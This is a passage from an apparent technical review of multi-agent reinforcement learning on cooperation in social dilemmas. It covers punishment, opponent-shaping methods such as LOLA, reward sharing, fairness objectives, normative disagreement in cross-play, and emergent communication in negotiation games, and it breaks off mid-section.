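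Giving agents a way to punish does not by itself make them cooperate. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) added a punishing action to several standard methods. In the Coin Game, independent learners never learned to use it effectively and kept taking each other's coins.

The paper's own method has each agent train a second network to predict which of a co-player's actions would hurt it most. The agent then fines co-players for those actions, but less often if earlier fines had no effect. In the public-good game with five tokens, keeping the token earns a player 0.4 more than contributing it. If all four co-players fine a defector, contributing becomes the better choice once each fine exceeds 0.1. In simulations, all agents contributed when the fine was at least 0.3, even if imposing it reduced the punisher's reward by as much as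 1.4. At a fine of 0.2, all agents contributed only if punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 0.4 or less.

This is good evidence that learners respond to fines. It is weaker evidence about whether selfish agents would come to impose them, because a fixed rule determines when an agent punishes, and the agent has to give up some of its own reward to do so. The researchers also chose fines large enough to offset the gain from defecting.

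### Learning to shape a co-player's learning

An independent learner treats its co-player as part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduces LOLA, a learner that accounts for how its own policy will change what the co-player learns next.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the co-player has taken one learning step. It assumes that this step follows the co-player's own gradient, so that Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the co-player's step size. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses that Δθ₂ is itself a function of θ₁, because the co-player's gradient depends on what agent 1 does. For small steps, and with one parameter per agent, the update is

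θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first added term is the ordinary gradient step, with step size δ. In the second, the factor ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is how much agent 1 would gain if the co-player's parameter increased, and the factor ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ is how much a change in agent 1's parameter would push the co-player's learning toward that increase.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, this correction makes LOLA learn to defect even faster than an ordinary learner. With the payoffs from the first section, and p and q as the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 cooperate, the factors are 4 − p and −1. Agent 1 earns more when agent 2 cooperates, but agent 1's own cooperation increases agent 2's gain from defecting, so the correction pushes agent 1 to cooperate less.

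Repetition changes the sign. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Agent 1 always defects after a defection and cooperates with probability s after agent 2 has cooperated. The average payoffs per round are

V₁ = 1 − sq + 4q − sq² and V₂ = 1 − q + 4sq − sq².

At s = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the slope of V₁ in s is −0.75, so an ordinary learner loses the little reciprocity it has. The two factors of the correction are now 3.6 and 3, so with η = 0.1 the correction is 0.1 × 3.6 × 3 = 1.08. This outweighs the −0.75, and agent 1 becomes more reciprocal. Once s exceeds one third, agent 2's own gradient points towards cooperation.

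Foerster and colleagues found the same effect with policies that respond to both players' last moves. Across 50 training runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners mostly ended in mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA learners learned to play something close to tit-for-tat. LOLA also had the highest average return in a tournament against other learning methods.

The basic version of LOLA needs the co-player's parameters and reward function, although Foerster and colleagues also made a version that estimates the parameters from behaviour. When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. It also notes that LOLA can push agents away from stable points where they could have settled. The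 paper's own method makes the agents' assumptions about each other consistent. *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor, which blends LOLA with a more stable rule. In Tang and colleagues' tests on the Coin Game, LOLA agents learned to leave some, but not all, of each other's coins alone.

### Inferring the co-player within an episode

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without a formula for how the co-player learns. Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Each agent has a small neural network with a memory of the whole episode.

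The design depends on training each agent against a mix of co-players. Half of its episodes are against another learning agent, and half are against simple fixed players. Each fixed player is defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent has to work out which kind of co-player it has from the moves alone, and adapt before the 100 rounds are over.

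Weis and colleagues trained some agents with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. Others learned to predict how an episode would continue, simulated 15 rounds ahead for each possible action, and favoured the actions with better results. On average over ten runs, both kinds of agent came to cooperate with other learning agents. Both ended in mutual defection if the researchers removed the fixed players or told the agents at the start whom they were facing.

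Extortion helps explain why agents cooperate less when they know more. In the reciprocity example above, if agent 1 sets s at 1/2, agent 2's best constant policy is to cooperate every time. Agent 1 then averages 4 per round and agent 2 only 1.5, the same uneven split as in the theory of repeated play. Agent 1 can extort a co-player that adapts to increase its own reward, but not one that ignores agent 1's behaviour.

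To test the explanation, the researchers first trained an agent only against fixed players, and it learned to find a good reply to each within the episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, earning about 1.25 per round with A2C and about 0.9 with the predictive method. Finally, they trained two extortionists against each other. As each pushed the other to give in, both became more cooperative. In the mixed pool, the random players keep every agent adaptable, which makes this mutual pressure possible. An agent that knows whom it is facing from the start does not need to adapt during play, so its co-player has no adaptation to exploit.

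The last stage was unstable with A2C, and in some runs the pair went back to defecting. The evidence also comes from a single game with two players, two actions and one cooperative outcome that both would accept. The method gives agents a reason to stop defecting, but these results do not show how they would choose between two ways of cooperating.

### Pairing agents from separate training runs

Most of these experiments test agents with their training partners. But in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues trained 40 pairs of LOLA agents on the asymmetric Bach-or-Stravinsky game, repeated many times, and then paired agents from different runs at random. The table shows average payoffs per round, with the row player first.

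| Test | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Self-play (partners from the same run) | 2.69, 1.34 |
| Cross-play (partners from different runs) | 1.30, 0.70 |

In self-play nearly every pair did well, but some always went to Bach, some always went to Stravinsky, and some took turns. In cross-play an agent that expected one of these arrangements often met an agent that expected another. Average payoffs were almost the same as the 1.33 and 0.67 that the players would get by randomising independently in the one-shot game, so training gave almost no average benefit with an unfamiliar partner. By contrast, Stastny and colleagues report in their later paper that LOLA agents from different runs cooperated without trouble in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate.

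LOLA agents drift into an arrangement by chance. The researchers also tested agents with an explicit idea of what is fair, using approximate Markov tit-for-tat, a method that Lerer and Peysakhovich devised in 2017. Such an agent trains one policy that maximises a welfare function and another that punishes, and switches to the second when it detects defection. Some agents used the utilitarian sum and others a sum with a penalty for inequality. Over 40 runs, the cross-play results were:

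| Welfare functions | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequality-averse | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the mixed pairs, one agent always chose Bach and the other always chose Stravinsky. Both were following cooperative strategies, but each would have done better by switching to the other's choice. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. The agents did not punish each other, because in this game the method did not count the other's choice as defection.

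The zeros are partly due to the game's simplicity. The later paper adds a harder test, a version of the Coin Game in which the most productive arrangement favours one player. On a scale where 1 is the best result under either welfare function, two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents 0.95, but a mixed pair scored 0.12. Here the agents did mistake each other's idea of fairness for defection, and punished it. When the two agents swapped roles, the score was 0.92, presumably because each was then willing to accept the arrangement that favoured the other. A difference in principles does harm when each agent's principle suits its own interests, and an agent's owner is most likely to choose a principle that does.

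### Agents that accept several welfare functions

The later paper's remedy is to give an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one and picks again at random from the set if the co-player seems to be following a different one. It punishes only if no acceptable welfare function explains the co-player's actions. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common. In the modified Coin Game, a utilitarian agent scored 0.69 with a flexible partner and 0.12 with an inflexible one. Du and colleagues describe a related approach to unfamiliar partners in general. An agent learns policies for several types of partner and classifies each new partner by its actions.

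The working draft has a version in which the agents talk first. Each announces the welfare functions it would accept, and they pick one at random from those that both have named. If there are none, each follows its own favourite. The payoffs are:

| | Column accepts both | Column insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| Row accepts both | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Row insists on the sum | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both are flexible, they do as well as with a coin toss. But if the other player stays flexible, the row player can gain 1 by insisting on the sum, and the column player can gain 0.5 by insisting on equality. If both insist, they get nothing. This is the structure of Chicken, with flexibility corresponding to swerving. The agents now disagree about what to announce instead of which concert to choose. If both had liked the two concerts equally, they would have lost nothing by accepting either one, and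 nobody could have exploited their flexibility.

Better training cannot remove this tradeoff entirely. If the row player's policy belongs to an equilibrium with payoffs of 4 and 1, and the column player's policy belongs to one with payoffs of 2 and 2, the row player can get at most 2 when they play each other. Otherwise it could gain by departing from the second equilibrium, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the column player can get at most 1. Stastny and colleagues conclude that a policy that exceeds these limits against such partners cannot be part of an equilibrium, and is therefore exploitable. Equilibrium policies do not always reach the limits either, as the zeros above show.

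Their flexible agents also had help that real ones might lack. The researchers wrote the list of welfare functions by hand, and each agent knew the other's rewards exactly. An agent that had to guess those rewards could not easily tell whether a partner had a different idea of fairness or was just taking more.

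## Simulations in which agents learn from a group reward

When agents trained on their own rewards fail to cooperate, the simplest remedy is to train each of them on the group's total reward instead. This removes the conflict of interest, but it also means choosing the sum of rewards as the welfare function.

### One reward for everyone

Guo and colleagues trained agents on individual rewards, on a common reward and on three blends of the two. In a blend, each agent gives its co-players' rewards a fixed fraction of the weight it gives its own. With a fraction of 0.25, an apple that a co-player picks is worth a quarter as much to the agent as one it picks itself. The table shows mean returns.

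| Game | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, rooms with one entrance | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest, rooms with two entrances | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
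| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

The common reward beat individual rewards in all nine games, but a blend of the two did better than either in four of them. The blend's advantage was small in Coop Mining and Mushrooms. In Clean Up, agents that gave co-players' rewards half the weight of their own earned 1,780, compared with 970 under the common reward, although returns with that weighting varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 340).

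In Gift Refinement, by contrast, return fell by a third at a fraction of 0.75. Guo and colleagues suggest that the incentive to free-ride is especially strong there. However, a token triples when an agent gives it away, so at 0.75 a gift is worth 2.25 to the giver, while keeping the token is worth 1. The drop in return may therefore have more to do with learning than with incentives.

The table reports only returns. The return in Clean Up can be high even if some agents spend all their time cleaning and never eat an apple, so the table cannot show how the games would rank under the minimum or the product.

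### Who caused the reward?

A common reward makes credit assignment harder, and the problem gets worse as the group grows. Suppose every agent receives the group's average reward, and each co-player picks an apple with probability 1/2 at each step. If the agent picks an apple itself, the average rises by 1/n, where n is the number of agents. The co-players' random picks add noise to the average with a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/(2n). With two agents, the effect of the agent's own apple is twice the size of this noise. With five agents the two are equal, and with 17 the effect is half the noise. Using the sum instead of the average multiplies both by n, so their ratio stays the same. An agent may also receive a high reward while doing nothing useful, which gives it little reason to improve. Researchers call this the lazy-agent problem.

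Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, proved that as a team grows, its average reward approaches a constant and so carries less and less information about what any member did. They also proved that in some games, adding teammates helps an agent learn at first. For example, a switch might give no reward to the agent that presses it but let another agent collect one elsewhere. An agent without teammates gets nothing when it presses the switch. If a teammate is collecting the reward at that moment, the agent gets half of it and can learn that the switch matters.

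In a small test game of this kind, a lone agent achieved 25% of the best possible reward and a pair achieved 67%, but adding more members helped little. In Clean Up, the average reward per agent was highest in teams of two or four. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch of river. Teams of two to four also did best in Neural MMO, a large simulated world in which agents forage for food and water.

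In all these tests the team was the whole population, so a bigger team also meant more agents sharing the same map. The average number of apples per agent could fall for that reason alone, even while the total rose.

### Small teams in a fixed population

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, avoided this confusion by always putting six agents in Clean Up, divided into three teams of two. Each agent learned from a weighted mix of its own reward, its team's average and the average of all six:

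| Weight on own reward | Weight on team | Weight on everyone | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 306 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299 |

Agents that shared rewards only within their team, with no weight on their own reward, also did at least 30% better than agents that shared rewards with everyone.

The difference came from how the agents divided the work. When all six shared all their rewards, four usually cleaned and only two picked apples. The cleaners received so much from the two pickers that they had little reason to try picking. When the agents put a small weight on their own rewards, two cleaned and four picked.

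The researchers also measured equality, but they used rewards after sharing, which are perfectly equal by definition under complete sharing. If we instead count the apples each agent picked, and assume that all pickers do equally well, the Gini coefficient is 0.67 with two pickers and 0.33 with four. The mix with some self-interest therefore has a higher total than complete sharing by either measure, but whether it is more or less equal depends on whether we count the apples each agent picked or the rewards each received after sharing.

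In a second experiment, 25 agents in five teams played prisoner's dilemmas with random partners. When the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, agents that shared rewards only within their team learned to cooperate with teammates and, in almost every case, with outsiders. They did so even though the calculated incentives favoured defection. The researchers suspect that sharing within the team gave steadier feedback in favour of cooperation, but they did not test this separately.

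### How much of its own reward can an agent keep?

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, suppose each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and receives 1 − s of the other's. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 and defecting yields 5s, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.6. Against a defector, cooperating yields 5(1 − s) and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.8. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other agent does when s is below 0.6. The game becomes Chicken when s is between 0.6 and 0.8, and remains a prisoner's dilemma when s is above 0.8.

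Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, call the threshold of 0.6 the game's self-interest level. It is the largest share of its own reward each agent can keep and still prefer to cooperate in every case. In larger groups, the co-players split the remaining 1 − s equally. In the game with five tokens, contributing lowers an agent's own reward by 0.4 and raises the reward of each of the other four by 0.6. With sharing, contributing changes what the agent receives by −0.4s + 0.6(1 − s) = 0.6 − s, so the level is again 0.6.

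Cooperation can also be partial. If the pool tripled the first half of each token and doubled the second half, agents would contribute half a token when s is between 0.4 and 0.6, and a whole token when s is below 0.4.

In a simulated world, researchers must estimate the level by training. Willis and colleagues started with a single agent and added others until there were seven, all learning from their own rewards. They then lowered s in stages and looked for the highest value at which the group's total reward was not significantly below the best total. Starting from selfish agents makes the test demanding, because the agents must leave a bad equilibrium rather than just avoid one.

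In Harvest, groups of up to four agents managed without any sharing, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches. With seven agents, the total rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29, so the level lies between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, it lies between 0.25 and 0.29, where the totals were 4,613 and 4,173 respectively. This estimate is less secure because those totals are relatively close and it rests on only five runs and a lenient significance threshold of 10%.

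An s of 0.29 among seven agents means that each counts its own apple about two and a half times as much as a co-player's. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents on an open Harvest map needed to count all apples equally. At a fraction of 0.5, the agents earned only two thirds of the best return. The studies used different maps and training procedures, so each estimate applies to a game and a training procedure together. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only played alone, cooperation also emerged slightly above the estimated level, although more slowly.

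Their third game, a version of Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent does best by eating the kind that rewards everyone, because its co-players will later eat more of them too. Agents trained without the gradual addition of players did not learn this, so they looked like selfish agents in a dilemma when they were just bad at pursuing their own interests. Guo and colleagues used a version with different regrowth rules, in which sharing did raise returns.

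The self-interest level assumes that the group's goal is to maximise the sum of the agents' rewards, so it depends on the units in which each agent's reward is measured. If we triple agent 2's rewards in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the agents 3 and 9, for a sum of 12. But if agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects, they get 0 and 15, which is a higher sum. A common reward would therefore train agent 1 to let agent 2 exploit it. The product of the rewards would still be higher under mutual cooperation.

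How much each agent ends up with also depends on whether agents actually transfer their rewards or only learn from the blend. In Clean Up, one of the seven agents became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples. Suppose the other six pick 100 each and s is 0.25. If the agents transfer rewards, the cleaner ends up with 75 and each picker with 87.5. If the rewards are blended only during training, the cleaner ends up with nothing.

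### Penalties for being ahead or behind

Agents can also learn to dislike inequality. Hughes and colleagues introduced inequity-averse agents to sequential social dilemmas in 2018. With two agents, agent 1 learns from

r₁ − α·max(r₂ − r₁, 0) − β·max(r₁ − r₂, 0),

where α is the penalty for being behind and β the penalty for being ahead. In larger groups the agent averages these penalties over its co-players.

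In the prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator is now worth 5 − 5β instead of 5. If β is above 0.4, this is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. But cooperating with a defector is worth −5α, which is never better than the 1 from mutual defection. The penalties can therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium because two defectors get equal payoffs and so incur no penalty.

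*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this. Inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate in its prisoner's dilemma, both with the original payoffs and after uniform rescaling. Rescaling does not change the threshold for β, so it cannot explain the failure. In the paper's alternative, agents exchange the difference between their rewards. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected announces its reward, and each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus that number. If a defector earns 5 while its partner averages 0, the reply of −5 leaves the defector with 0 and the partner with 5. Cooperating is then the better choice in every case, with no weights to tune. The researchers prove that this still works if all payoffs are rescaled together, but they do not claim that learning always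 reaches cooperation.

In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) tested inequity aversion in groups of four agents. The agents failed to learn effectively in Clean Up. In Harvest they had the lowest Gini coefficient of seven methods, 0.087, but mostly because their returns were similarly poor.

### A target angle

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preferences about how much they and others receive. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a reward. An agent's reward angle is

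θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

The angle θ is 0° if only the agent earns a reward, 45° if its reward equals the others' average, and 90° if only the others earn a reward. Each agent has a target angle θ* and learns from its own reward minus w·|θ* − θ|, where w sets how strongly the agent prefers its target.

With w at 0.05 per degree, the prisoner's dilemma looks like this to an agent:

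| Outcome | Own and other's payoff | Value at target 45° | Value at target 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Agent defects, other cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| Agent cooperates, other defects | 0, 5 | −2.25 | 0.00 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1.00 | −1.25 |

Agents that want equality are in a stag hunt again. Agents with a target of 90° prefer to cooperate whatever the other does.

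In the simulations of Guo and colleagues, too, agents with a target of 45° achieved little in Clean Up, earning a return of 51. With a target of 90° they earned 1,411, well above the 970 from the common reward. On the open Harvest map, however, agents with a target of 90° earned only 255, compared with 420 from the common reward, because they left apples for one another and none of them ate enough.

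McKee and colleagues asked whether all agents in a population should have the same target. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five for each episode, in Clean Up and a version of Harvest. Some populations had a single target for all agents, while in others the targets varied around an average with a standard deviation of 6° to 11°. Equality in this table is 1 minus the Gini coefficient.

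| Targets | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Pure altruists are rewarded only for what the others collect, so some agents have to act against their own target for the group to earn anything. In Harvest, a few specialised in collecting apples while most served the group, which gave the highest total reward and the lowest equality. If we multiply the total by the equality score as a rough compromise, the altruists fall from first place to last, at about 450, and the mixed population with an average of 75° comes first, at about 890. In Clean Up, that mixed population is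 best both on total reward and on total multiplied by equality. Mixed populations also had a higher median return, at 27.8 compared with 15.8 in Harvest and 14.4 compared with 4.2 in Clean Up.

The paper attributes this to diversity, but its design makes that hard to establish. There was no uniform population at 75°, so the good result there might come from the angle rather than the mixture. Uniform and mixed populations share only one average, 45°, where the mixed ones collected slightly more in both games but were less equal in Clean Up. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets seemed to raise the median return slightly in Harvest when the average was high, but this effect was not clear in Clean Up.

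### Changing the learning step

The methods so far change what the agents learn from. Others leave the rewards alone and change how each agent updates its policy.

Li and colleagues call their method altruistic gradient adjustment. It works with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Let g be the slopes of the agents' own losses, g_c the slopes of the group's loss, and H_c the matrix that records how g_c changes as the policies change. The agents then move against

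g_c + λ(g + H_c g_c).

The first term represents the group's interest, and g represents each agent's individual interest. The last term depends on the curvature of the group's loss. The method sets the sign of λ so that the adjustment moves the agents towards stable points of the group's objective and away from unstable ones.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, when both agents cooperate half the time, the combined return has a slope of 2 towards cooperation for each agent. The agent's own return has a slope of −1.5, and the curvature term adds 4. With λ = 1 these sum to 4.5, so the agents learn to cooperate faster than they would from the combined return alone.

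In a public-good game for two players, where the best possible total is 3, the method averaged 2.90 over 50 runs. Agents that followed only the combined return averaged 2.81, and those that followed their own returns averaged 2.32. In Clean Up with five agents, the method's total was 105, about 56% above the next best, which came from a method that adds part of the group's total to each agent's own reward. It also had the highest total in Harvest and the highest equality scores in both games, though with only three runs of each. In a StarCraft II battle, where each of ten units earned reward for the damage it inflicted, the team won 93% of its fights, but win rate does not measure how the reward was spread.

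In Clean Up and Harvest, the group's loss already included a fairness term, so the adjusted learning step may not fully explain the equality results. Each adjusted step took about 2.7 times as long as an ordinary learning step in the public-good game, although the method needed only about a third as many steps.

Kim and Sycara designed their method to make returns equal. Each agent compares the gradient of its own return with that of the group's average return. If the two gradients agree, the agent follows a weighted mix of them. If they conflict, it follows the gradient of the objective that currently has the lower value, after removing the part that would harm the other objective.

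Suppose a policy has two adjustable parameters. The agent's own return rises fastest in the direction (2, 0), and the group's average return rises fastest in the direction (−1, 1). These directions conflict because a small step along either one lowers the other return. If the agent earns less than the average, the method moves the parameters in the direction (1, 1), which raises the agent's own return and, for a small step, leaves the average unchanged. If the agent earns more than the average, the method moves them in the direction (0, 1), which raises the average and leaves the agent's own return unchanged.

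With only one parameter, there may be no such direction. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent can only raise or lower its probability of cooperating, and its own interest always opposes the group's. Removing the conflicting part leaves nothing, so the agents would stay where they started. Kim and Sycara prove that, under certain assumptions, neither objective falls and the gap between them closes. Their proof that the gap closes assumes that conflicts keep recurring, which they admit may not hold in practice.

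They tested the method in an unfair version of the Coin Game, in which 15 of every 16 coins are green. If each agent takes only its own colour, the green agent gets 15 and the red agent gets 1. Letting the red agent take a green coin gives it 1 but costs the green agent 3, the lost coin and the penalty of 2. The best number of coins to yield therefore depends on the welfare function:

| Welfare function | Green coins yielded per 16 coins | Green agent | Red agent | Sum |
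|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Product | 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Minimum | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

No method can come first on all three. In the experiments, training on the group's average reward gave the green agent a much higher return than the other agent. The new method gave the two agents nearly identical returns and achieved the highest minimum return.

In Clean Up, Kim and Sycara placed two of the four agents near the river and two near the orchard. Their method had the highest product and minimum, and its mean was about as high as that of agents trained to maximise the mean. Its Gini coefficient was 0.22, compared with 0.56 for those agents. In Harvest, it had the highest mean, product and minimum. The ranking in these two games seems fairly robust to the choice of measure, although Kim and Sycara had only four runs and tuned the weight on the group's interest separately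 for each game.

Altruistic gradient adjustment did badly in Kim and Sycara's version of Clean Up, although it did best in Li and colleagues' version. The starting positions differed, and Kim and Sycara used the plain average as the group's objective, without the fairness term.

### Training on a fair objective

If maximizing the sum of expected returns leads to unequal outcomes, researchers can train agents on another welfare function from the start. Xu and colleagues compared this sum with the product of expected returns in Clean Up. Seven agents trained on the product picked about 120 apples per episode in total, while agents trained on the sum picked about 40. Only two agents learned to harvest under the sum, with a Gini coefficient close to 0.8, while all seven picked similar numbers under the product.

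Agents trained on the sum of rewards thus achieved a lower sum than agents trained on the product. The sum objective cannot explain this, since the product-trained agents' behaviour would have scored higher under it. The sum-trained agents failed to find that behaviour, probably because of the credit-assignment problem. The product gives less weight to the rewards of high earners, so a few of them no longer dominate the group reward.

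However, training lasted only 300,000 steps, compared with 160 million in the Clean Up experiments with small teams. Agents trained on the sum might have caught up if training had continued. Xu and colleagues also note that their proofs do not cover the use of the product in their learning method.

They then varied how much weight each agent gave to the others' returns. Agent i maximised log Vᵢ + α·Σ log Vⱼ, where the sum runs over its co-players. The agents picked the most apples at α = 0.7 and the fewest at α = 1, where they all had the same objective. As with the plain sum, the group did better when each agent gave some extra weight to its own return.

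For a social dilemma with two players, Xu and colleagues derive how large α must be for mutual cooperation to become an equilibrium. If the temptation T exceeds the reward R, the threshold is log(T/R) / log(R/S), where S is the sucker's payoff. The formula needs positive payoffs, so applying it to the prisoner's dilemma from the first section requires adding a constant to every payoff. Adding 1 gives a threshold of 0.29, and adding 10 gives 0.55. A designer who trains agents on the product therefore has to decide what level of payoff counts as zero.

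## Simulations in which learning agents can send messages

Researchers usually let learning agents communicate by giving each one a second kind of action. At every step, the agent chooses a move and also picks a symbol from a fixed list, and the other agents receive that symbol at the next step as part of their observations. If the symbol has no other effect on the game, it is called cheap talk. The agents have to learn both what to send and how to respond, and in most experiments they learn this from the same rewards they use to learn which moves to make.

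### How symbols get a meaning

The symbols mean nothing at first. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) explains that the agents start with random parameters and no list of words. Symbol 4 can come to mean "I am going to the river" if the agents happen to use it that way and receive more reward as a result.

Learning agents have difficulty starting to communicate. Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize, only the sender can see which, and both agents get 1 if the listener opens the right box. If the sender picks symbols at random, both agents average 1/2 however the listener responds, and if the listener ignores the symbols, they average 1/2 whatever the sender sends. Neither agent therefore has a reward gradient to follow until chance makes one of them slightly consistent. This is the babbling equilibrium again, and agents can get stuck in it here even though their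 interests are identical.

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a way to make this easier, in which agents exchange vectors of numbers instead of symbols so that training can pass error signals from the listener's network back into the sender's. But this in effect turns the two agents into one large network, which makes little sense for agents that belong to different owners. With symbols, each agent learns only from its own reward.

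Agents may communicate successfully with symbols that don't work like human words. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that learned to tell each other which of two photographs was the target. The agents did nearly as well when the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise, so their symbols probably referred to shallow visual features rather than to objects such as dogs or cars.

### Negotiating over a pool of items

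Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had a private value, from 0 to 10, for an item of each kind. On its turn, an agent could either propose which items to take for itself or accept the other's last proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The researchers drew the number of turns at random, between 4 and 10, because with a fixed limit of ten the first agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

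In one game from the paper, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Each pepper was worth 8 to both agents, each cherry was worth 7 to agent A and 3 to agent B, and the strawberry was worth 1 to A and 2 to B.

| Turn | Proposer | Peppers, cherries and strawberries it would take | A's reward if accepted | B's reward if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |
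| 2 | B | 4, 2, 0 | 30 | 38 |
| 3 | A | 3, 4, 0 | 52 | 21 |
| 4 | B | 4, 1, 0 | 37 | 35 |

The first proposal was invalid because there was only one strawberry. A accepted the last proposal, which gave the pair 72 of a possible 77.

These agents could see each other's proposals, which became binding once accepted. In other runs, they could send non-binding strings of symbols. When the researchers closed the proposal channel, an agent still made proposals, but its partner had to accept or refuse them unseen. Cao and colleagues compared selfish agents with "prosocial" agents, which each received the sum of both agents' rewards. The table shows the pair's mean total reward as a share of the highest possible total.

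| What agents could see | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Proposals | 0.81 to 0.95 (middle half of results) | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents that saw proposals learned to compromise, getting roughly equal shares that were each worth more than half of what the whole pool was worth to them. When they saw only symbols, one agent or the other took everything. The score of 0.75 doesn't show this, because a one-sided split can still score high. In the example above, A would get 76 by taking the whole pool, which is 99% of the highest possible total, and B would get nothing.

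Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the agents' private values from the symbols they sent. Its accuracy was 21% and 25% for the two selfish agents, barely above the 20% expected by chance. For the prosocial pair, it was 81% for agent B and 26% for agent A, so B had learned to report its values and A used them to work out the division. But prosocial agents have the same reward, so cheap talk helped only when the agents had no conflict of interest.

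In another experiment, one agent trained with ten partners, some selfish and some prosocial. In the one case where prosocial agents learned to use the symbols, the partners used them very differently. The correlations between their symbol frequencies ranged from about −0.23 to 0.27, so a code learned with one partner might be useless with another. When half the partners were prosocial and a selfish agent could tell its partners apart, it took almost everything from the prosocial ones.

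### How much conflict is too much

Cao and colleagues took their results as evidence that language emerges only between cooperative agents. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues disagreed in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), and tested levels of conflict between full cooperation and full competition. In their game, the sender and the receiver each have a target on a circle, and the two targets are a fixed angle apart. Only the sender knows where the targets are. The receiver picks a point, and each agent's loss is the distance in degrees from that point to its own target. At 0° the agents want the same thing, and at 180° one agent's loss is always the other's gain.

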